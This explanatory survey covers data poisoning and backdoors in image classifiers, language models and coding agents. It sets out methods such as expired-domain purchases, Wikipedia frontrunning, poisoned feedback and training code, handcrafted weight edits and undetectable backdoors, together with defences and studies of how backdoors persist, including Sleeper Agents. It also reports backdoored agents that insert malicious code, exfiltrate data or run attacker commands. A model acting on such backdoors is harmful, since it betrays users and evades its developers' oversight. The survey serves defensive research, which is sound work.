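| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Attackers can generally buy control of a larger share of older datasets, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of over 0.1% of its images on the day it was released.

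Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues measured how many people do this by buying six expired domains from each dataset and logging the requests that arrived. Their server answered these requests only with error messages. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made few unrelated requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

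The buyer of a domain can't change the captions in the index but can read them all, so an attacker can find a useful caption and put an unrelated image at its address. The attacker is therefore not limited to clean-label poisoning. Carlini and colleagues tested this in a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) that a buyer could have controlled for $1,000. A model trained on the result gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, a safety filter classified a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted poisoning without a trigger, so they demonstrate the access route but not a backdoor.

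### The timing of Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied them. An edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it a minute later. The researchers call an attack timed this way *frontrunning*.

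The program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the team could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach an article. Their estimate of the true time was also uncertain by about half an hour. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these figures article by article, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They calculated this from past edits and changed no articles.

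At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would need about 3,850 edits. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks vandals, so Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 6.5% of all articles. But they counted only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again after an edit is reverted.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. The estimated success rate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages studied. Rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

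### What became of the fixes

The proposed fix for expired domains uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the index lists the hash of every image, a download program can discard any image whose hash no longer matches.

The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The team also added a hash check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, so the practice had not become standard.

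One reason may be that the hash check discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash, and a strict check would discard 62% of the available images. A looser comparison that ignores small changes would keep the resized and re-encoded images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it. Hashes also protect only against changes made after the maintainer computed the hashes.

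For Wikipedia, the team proposed visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours when making a snapshot. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from randomly timed edits, because moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers undo about 50% of the vandalism they eventually catch within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave about a fifth as much of it in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. Neither change stops an edit that looks correct to a moderator. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

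General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare them against. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. They leave the details to future work.

### Labels and user feedback

Many developers pay crowdworkers to label data. An annotator who can assign labels but not edit images can still turn a feature already in the images, such as graffiti on stop signs, into a trigger by mislabeling every sign that has it.

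Collecting several labels for each example makes this harder. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each photograph and the majority decides. An attacker who runs a share q of the accounts then controls a label with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

An attacker with 5% of the annotator accounts controls only 0.7% of the labels. This protection disappears if annotators write the training examples themselves, as they often do for language models, because each annotator then controls the full text of the examples they write.

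Developers also use people's judgements about which of two answers is better to train chatbots. They typically train a *reward model* to predict these judgements and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to prompts and prefers the harmful answer. The attacker had to poison around 5% of the feedback for the backdoor to carry over to the chatbot. That is a much larger share than in the pre-training experiments, probably because the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores instead of directly from the poisoned judgements.

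Ordinary users can also add to a model's training data if the company trains on their ratings or conversations. They don't know which conversations the company will select, but they can open many accounts to improve their chances. A customer of a fine-tuning service can choose all the training examples, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the resulting model normally serves only that customer. To harm anyone else, the customer would have to build the model into a product that other people use.

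### Outsourced training and insiders

The contractor in *BadNets* trained the whole model, so it had all three kinds of access. A contractor who only supplies data has write access to that data but no control over the training. The customer can also check the delivered examples.

Employees can have any combination of powers. An engineer who maintains the data pipeline may be able to add examples without touching the training code, and one who runs the training may be able to change the code or replace the final weights. The fixes that Carlini and colleagues propose don't protect against insiders, because they rely on everyone who maintains, collects or distributes the dataset being honest.

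At least one company has confirmed sabotage by an insider. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It did not describe the interference as a backdoor.

### Downloaded models

Training a large model is so expensive that many developers start from an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and change. An attacker can download it too, train a backdoor into the copy and publish it. The attacker chooses all the added data and all the training settings, and needs no access to the victim's systems, but getting the victim to use the copy is difficult.

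Putting a backdoor into an open model can take little hardware or time. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one person with a single graphics processor put the same backdoor into five open models, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models inserted malicious code whenever the user asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested.

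In this case the attacker doesn't need access to the model's inputs, because a programmer who works on Linux supplies the trigger during normal work. NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control over test inputs, which is true when the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign but not here. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a similar demonstration, in which the model secretly emailed data out when it worked on drug development. Origin presents it as a small reproduction of earlier research.

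A widely repeated report from July 2026 describes a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches information security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). The report is based on Paxton-Fear's own posts on X, and the Russian article *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detail. Paxton-Fear first trained an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept that style even when told to change back. Ten training examples then made it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

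Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. A model that regularly writes flawed code, whatever the request, has a general defect, which ordinary testing is more likely to expose than a backdoor. The account also omits the model's name and the success rate, so the ten examples can't be compared with the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in fine-tuning. The price covers altering one's own copy of the model but not persuading anyone to install it.

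In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers extended the warning to companies that build their own coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on post-training through poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model's weights). Both can lead an agent to run malicious commands on its host computer. With a poisoned dataset, the company plants the backdoor itself when it trains on the data. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor, so the attacker must have had control of training.

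A backdoor can also let the attacker extract data that a company later uses to fine-tune the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider a publisher who trains a backdoor into an open model before release. A company fine-tunes that model on private data and offers it to users. The publisher can extract some of the private data by querying the fine-tuned model. They tested the attack on four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

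People disagree about whether open weights make such attacks easier to detect. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that we can analyse an ordinary program completely, even without its source code, but can't predict a model's behaviour from its weights. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that auditors need the weights for most detection methods, and that a maliciously altered copy has a different hash from the official release. Checking the hash protects users from altered copies, but not from a backdoor that the original publisher planted.

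### Attacks through the training code

An attacker who controls the training code can plant a backdoor without supplying or seeing any data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who has altered an open-source library that computes the loss. The victim downloads the library and trains on clean, private data. The attacker cannot watch the training or inspect the finished model, which is why the attack is called blind.

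During training, the altered code makes temporary copies of the victim's examples, adds the trigger to them and assigns the attacker's labels. It then minimises a combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where a lies between 0 and 1. The right balance depends on the victim's data and model, which the attacker can't see. The code therefore chooses a automatically at each step, so that the combined gradient is as short as possible. A small step against that gradient lowers both losses, unless no direction can improve both at once. This method replaces knowledge that the attacker would otherwise need.

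Malicious training code can create poisoned examples that exist only in the computer's memory, so searching the stored training set won't reveal them. In one demonstration, a network that normally counted the people in a photograph identified individuals when the trigger was present. In another, a film review classifier gave a positive rating to any review that mentioned a particular name. To write such code, the attacker has to know what kind of task the victim is training for, but not which architecture or examples the victim will use.

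### Weights written by hand

An attacker who has a model's finished weights can add a backdoor without training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the parameters of trained image networks. They looked for neurons that contributed little to accuracy on clean images, changed their weights so that they responded to the trigger, and strengthened their effect on the target label. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on four datasets and four architectures, with little loss of clean accuracy. The method uses the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum describe, but the attacker finds it by inspecting the network instead of relying on training.

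Microsoft applied the same idea to an AI agent in November 2026. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent model a hidden malicious behaviour. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when a particular trigger appears. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect the backdoor by identifying unusual edits in the weights.

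These attackers need to know the model's architecture and weights, which they already have, but not how it was trained or on what data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Microsoft's detection result does not apply to every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove that a malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor in two settings, which differ in what the tester can see.

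The construction works for any classifier if the tester can only query the model. It uses *digital signatures*, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Software companies use them to prove that an update is theirs. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if so. To find even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most of modern cryptography does. A tester who could read the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

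The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers simpler models. A model with *random Fourier features* draws many random directions gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, and computes one feature from each:

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\left(2\pi\, g_i^\top x + b_i\right)$$

Training adjusts only a linear last layer, which adds up the features with weights and classifies the input by the sign of the total. The malicious trainer uses honest data and follows the training algorithm correctly, but tampers with the random numbers. For a secret vector s, every product gᵢᵀs comes out close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period:

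$$\phi_i(x+s) \approx \cos\left(2\pi\, g_i^\top x + b_i + \pi\right) = -\phi_i(x)$$

Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier switches to the other label. If the directions had been drawn honestly, the shifts would differ between features, and no single vector would flip the sign of every feature.

The doctored gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction but look like ordinary draws from a bell curve along other directions. The guarantee assumes that *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE) is hard, which implies that no efficient algorithm can tell layered samples from ordinary ones. Cryptographers have shown that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They believe those problems are hard even for quantum computers,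 but nobody has proved it.

This backdoor needs no poisoned data. The attacker only needs to control the random numbers, which NIST includes in its definition of source code control. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks whose features change during training, so it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a modern language model.

### Real incidents

Apart from the sabotage at ByteDance, everything described so far is a demonstration. Most confirmed attacks on AI systems use other methods. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study in which the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Microsoft distinguishes such malware from a backdoor in the weights. Malware in a model file is ordinary program code, which can run as soon as someone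 loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't detect behaviour a model has learned.

Some reports of compromised models describe tests by security researchers. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes one in which a company's employees joined a Hugging Face account that a researcher controlled and uploaded private models to it. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and replace the models, and published one with malware inside. The case shows how someone can gain write access to a company's models without breaking into its computers, though it didn't involve a learned backdoor.

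Users have also corrupted a deployed system through its inputs. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after a group of users got it to post offensive messages. The posts were public and did not depend on a hidden trigger.

Some people are willing to poison training data as a form of protest, without being paid. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to feed AI systems false or corrupted material until they become less useful. The effect of this indiscriminate poisoning depends on the share of the training data that is corrupted, so the protesters would need far more text than someone planting a simple backdoor. Their material is also less likely to teach a model one consistent behaviour unless they coordinate.

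### Few attacks or poor detection?

Sceptics can point to the lack of confirmed cases. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the dataset study, Carlini (2023) observed that there were almost no "real" attacks despite some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models, even while arguing that the threat is serious. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that the editing technique Microsoft demonstrated in November had not been seen in use either.

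This absence is stronger evidence where an attack would probably have been noticed. To check for attacks through expired domains, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. Among the domains in CC-3M with more than ten images, they found one with a new owner and altered images, and it was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. An attacker who bought a domain and replaced its images would probably have left these signs, so attackers probably made little use of expired domains, at least in those two datasets up to 2022.

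No comparable search exists for backdoors in language models. Users have no reason to investigate a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase, and a company that found one might not announce it, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that attackers aren't using this route. The malware on Hugging Face shows that attackers already use model-sharing sites. It also suggests that they prefer ordinary malicious code, which is easier to write and works as soon as someone loads the file. But scanners can detect malware and not learned backdoors, so the known cases would be mostly malware even if both were common.

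Practitioners have taken poisoning seriously but done little about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations. When asked which attack on machine learning would harm them most, they named poisoning most often, but 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The interviews predate today's language models and may not reflect current practice.

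Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and compared their answers with what researchers assume about attackers. Every type of attack they examined, including poisoning and backdoors, was possible in some real setting. But researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have in practice.

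## Whether a planted backdoor survives to deployment

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume an attacker who can access the training data and knows the victim's architecture and training algorithm. Such an attacker can still fail if the developer deletes the poisoned examples before training, if later training erases what the model learned from them, or if the trigger never reaches the finished model. An attacker who can only add documents can succeed if none of these happens.

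### The traces that poison leaves

Training on poisoned examples can make them easier to find. A network that answers "speed limit" whenever a sign has a sticker must compute something that differs sharply between signs with and without one. Among the pixels, the sticker is one small change among many larger natural ones, but in the features near the last layer it can be the largest difference of all. Tran and colleagues use this to clean a training set:

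1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every example with a given label and record its internal features, a list of numbers R(x).
3. Subtract the average list R̄ from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the resulting lists vary most.
5. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄)ᵀv)².
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have added.
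7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The graph paper can stand in for the internal features. With S = 1.5, π = 0.01 and a sticker of strength 25, the examples labelled "speed limit" form two clouds. Ordinary speed-limit signs centre on (−1.5, 0), and relabelled stop signs, about 1% of the total, centre on (1.5, 25). Each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. The gap between the clouds adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins their centres, where ε is the poisoned share of the label and Δ is the distance between the centres. Since Δ² = 3² + 25² = 634, the gap adds 6.2. The variance is therefore 7.2 along this line and 1 at right angles to it, so step 4 finds the line. Ordinary signs have an average score of about 1 and poisoned signs about 620.

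This extra variance is the *spectral signature*. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all poisoned examples from clean ones if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the example, the right-hand side is 606, so the sticker just meets the condition. The condition is cautious because it has to cover clouds of any shape. With bell-shaped clouds, a sticker of strength 7.7, enough to attack the quadratic neuron, also stands out clearly. But the guarantee does weaken as poison becomes rarer: a tenth as much poison has to lie about three times as far from the clean data.

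The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 relabelled images with a small mark. In the main results, the backdoored networks gave the target label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, this rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, which were too few to plant the backdoor again. The same calculation on raw pixels failed to find the poisoned images.

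The method removes some clean data. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images deletes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all, and at least 7,000 of those are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed in these tests.

### How attackers avoid the filter

The spectral signature appears because relabelled stop signs differ from the other examples with their label. Correctly labelled poison may not. Saha and colleagues tried the filter on their hidden trigger attack and even specified which class contained the poison. For each pair of classes, the filter flagged 135 of the 900 images, but for most pairs it flagged none of the 100 poisoned ones. Random selection would have found about 15. The poisoned images were closer to the average of the target class than many clean images were.

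Later filters use other traces. *SPECTRE* (2021) replaces the ordinary average and variance with estimates that outliers can't easily distort. Other methods cluster the examples by their features, or by the gradients they produce in training. *GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients to filter fine-tuning data for language models. It scores each example separately by how evenly the gradient of the model's output layer spreads over different directions, and discards examples with an unusually even spread. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the 2018 method to models that process program code.

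*TraceGuard* (2026) points out that attackers have repeatedly reduced such traces without weakening their attacks. The defender also has to decide how much data to delete without knowing what fraction is poisoned, and so risks leaving poison in or losing useful data. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors. Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), adds that a defence's success depends heavily on whether the defender has trusted examples and can inspect the network's internal features.

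Manoj and Blum proved a link between filtering and robust learning, but it doesn't give a developer a filter that works today against an unknown attack. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

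A developer might check a batch of outside data by training a small model on that batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that this test can miss a backdoor, because some poison has little effect until the developer mixes it with clean data.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, so a text filter would find nothing wrong. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so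 longer training does not explain the difference.

To show the effect on the boundary more clearly in images, the team further trained a small network that could already read handwritten digits. They used 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the team added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

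Without the ordinary 0s to 4s, the network can fit the poisoned images by changing how it classifies those digits, with or without a patch. Adding the ordinary images rules this out, because the boundary then has to separate an ordinary 3 from a patched 3, which differ only in the patch. A boundary that depends on the patch also affects how the network classifies other digits.

Clarke and colleagues offer a small regression model with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. It predicts that the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

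$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

for n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples. The number q is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones except for the trigger, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists crediting the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The trigger is a small part of the input, so c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples gives L = 0.76, close to the measured 72%.

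The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the attacker, and the German answers did disappear when the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. But the formula doesn't explain why one of the two language models learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. It also doesn't explain why more clean data weakened the backdoor again at very low poison fractions, when a batch held less than one poisoned example on average. The team worked with small models and did not test pre-training, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs at the tiny poison fractions possible there.

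### Why later clean training can leave the trigger region alone

Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in the same training run. Developers usually train a language model further after training it on poisoned data. Whether this further training removes a backdoor depends on how strongly clean examples affect the model's answers to triggered inputs.

Suppose the developer continues to train the poisoned linear classifier on ordinary signs only. Let s be the standard deviation of their yellowness. With the squared loss, each step of training on all the signs changes the yellowness weight to

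$$w_2 \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta s^2)\,w_2$$

where η is the learning rate. If s is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the weight halves in about 86 steps. If s is 0.01, halving it takes about 35,000 steps, and if ordinary signs don't vary in yellowness at all, the weight never changes. The directions in which a weak trigger is enough are therefore also the ones in which a backdoor lasts longest.

Correctly labelled signs *with* stickers would have a far larger effect. In the worked example with a sticker of strength 25, the average poisoned stop sign scores −0.59. If the developer shows the classifier that sign with the label "stop", the error is 1.59 and the yellowness is 25, so the sign pulls the weight back towards zero nearly 800 times as hard as an ordinary sign does on average.

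A similar calculation works for a neural network. One small training step on a clean example x changes the score of a triggered input t by approximately

$$\Delta f(t) \approx -\eta\;\ell'(x)\;\nabla f(x)^\top \nabla f(t)$$

where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the loss on x with respect to its score, and ∇f lists how much each parameter affects a score. The slope is close to zero if the model already gets x right with confidence, as a backdoored model usually does on ordinary inputs. The product of the two gradients is small if x and t depend on different parameters, as they do when the network has a separate detector for the trigger. Clean examples rarely fall in the trigger region, so little in the data pushes its boundary back.

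The argument is weaker when the later training teaches the model something new, because the model makes large errors at first, and correcting them can change parameters that the backdoor also uses. Measuring this overlap requires an experiment.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and tried to remove them with safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even *adversarial training*, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. We would expect this if the search found prompts near the trigger but not the trigger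 itself, because correcting the model on those prompts would narrow the range of inputs that activate the backdoor without removing it.

Hubinger and colleagues chose the training data that planted the backdoor, so their result shows that a backdoor can persist once it is in the model, but not that an outsider could have put it there.

### From a pre-training corpus to a working agent

Most researchers, including Saha and colleagues, test a model soon after poisoning it. Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from the pre-training corpus through every later stage to a finished agent that issues commands to a computer. Their attacker can add documents amounting to at most 0.1% of the corpus's tokens, but doesn't know the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rest of the data or the training recipe. The attacker also doesn't know the format of the agent's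 conversations or which tools the agent will have.

The team pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each. A poison fraction of 0.1% sounds small, but it amounts to about 100 million tokens here. All later training used clean data and had three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on about 144,000 examples, five times each. Most of them were an even mix of command-line tasks and general instructions, and the rest taught safe answers.
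- **Preference training** on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

One trigger was a kind of file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the victim's own request supplies the trigger. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new test prompts and let the agent try each one 32 times. The main figures count a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. The appendix also gives the share of single attempts that produced the command. After all three stages, the averages over three training runs were:

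| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works, because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker may need it to work only once. This is reasonable if the attempts involve many different requests, but the 32 attempts repeat the same prompt, and some prompts are much more vulnerable than others. In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked in 4.0% of single attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, about 73% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did, so trying again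 would not have helped the attacker on most prompts.

The backdoor became more visible during clean training. Right after pre-training, the natural trigger succeeded on 30% of prompts in the largest model. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded on 92%, and the next two stages barely changed that rate. A model fresh from pre-training hasn't yet been trained to act as an agent, so it has little opportunity to issue the attacker's command. Fine-tuning trained it to issue commands but did not contradict what it had learned about the trigger.

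The unpoisoned models never issued the attacker's command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts at the same kinds of tasks. They also performed about as well as the unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only the agent's general ability would have found nothing wrong.

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Three sizes are too few to predict what would happen in a frontier model. Success also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, ranging from 24% to 84% for the natural trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for the more effective of two ways to write the poisoned documents. With the other, even the largest model reached only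 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare string.

The amount of poison mattered a great deal. The run that reached 20% with the rare string used 500,000 poisoned documents, and a separate run with 50,000 reached 0.8%. In five runs with 250 documents, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes.

The team added the poison to a corpus that its publishers had already filtered, so the experiment doesn't measure how much poison would get past a filter. Even an imperfect filter could help, because removing 99.5% of the poison would reduce 100 million tokens to 500,000, an amount at which the rare string worked in only 0.07% of single attempts.

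### When later training does remove a backdoor

Clean training sometimes weakens or removes a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* and describe the evidence as mixed. Some researchers found that aggressive enough fine-tuning removes backdoors, while others found that fine-tuning alone may not be enough. An attacker can also design a backdoor to last by making the poisoned examples push the model's parameters in the same direction as ordinary training does.

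In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. One trigger switched the text to French, another to German, and others changed its mood or capitalization or produced a fixed sentence. The team then trained copies of each model on ordinary web text for 20 steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all the backdoors survived this training.

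Other copies had the same training, except that 1% of the texts, about 200, contained one of the triggers followed by the text's normal continuation. These were enough to remove the targeted backdoor. The result fits the argument about gradients well, because 200 texts in the trigger region did what about 20,000 clean texts had not. But the training lasted only 20 steps, and much longer clean training could give a different result.

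A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but removing one backdoor often removed others. Teaching the Llama model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, but teaching it to ignore a trigger for a fixed sentence left the French one almost intact. Bouger and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the model's internal activity. A backdoor disappeared when these changes were close to those its own removal would cause. All the triggers had the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore groups of three odd words, and a trigger of a different kind might survive.

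This suggests a defence in which the developer plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope of removing unknown backdoors as well. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents built from one 8-billion-parameter model. Planting the known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action, which means the trigger region remained but led to a different output.

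Training the model to ignore the known trigger removed most of the surviving backdoors. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. When it learned to announce the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the attack fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers of a model that now behaved normally. When a model had several backdoors, planting a known one erased only about 36% of them.

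In both studies, the training that removed the backdoors deliberately included triggered examples. Ordinary post-training lacks such examples, so these successes don't show that it makes a model safe. The natural trigger that Hu and colleagues used might be an exception, because a developer's clean data could happen to include many normal requests with such file paths. Those requests would fall inside the trigger region and should weaken the backdoor, but nobody has tested this.

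### Getting the trigger to the model

A backdoor that survives all later training still has no effect until the trigger appears in the model's input. A sticker on a stop sign works only if the camera captures it clearly enough. An attacker targeting an agent could put a rare string on a web page or in a message, but the agent has to read that text while doing a task in which it can issue commands. Hu and colleagues simulated this by adding the string to a short message attached to an unrelated task. The attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, about as often as when they put the string at a random place in the task itself (12.5%).

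The attacker doesn't have to deliver a natural trigger, and the trigger doesn't have to match the poisoned documents exactly. File paths that had never appeared in those documents worked as well as those that had. But the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor acts and has to choose a trigger that is common at the target and rare elsewhere. A trigger that is too common would make the agent misbehave during ordinary testing.

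Developers can also reword a prompt before the model sees it, which can destroy a rare string used as a trigger. A natural trigger, such as a file path, is harder to remove because the agent needs it to do its work.

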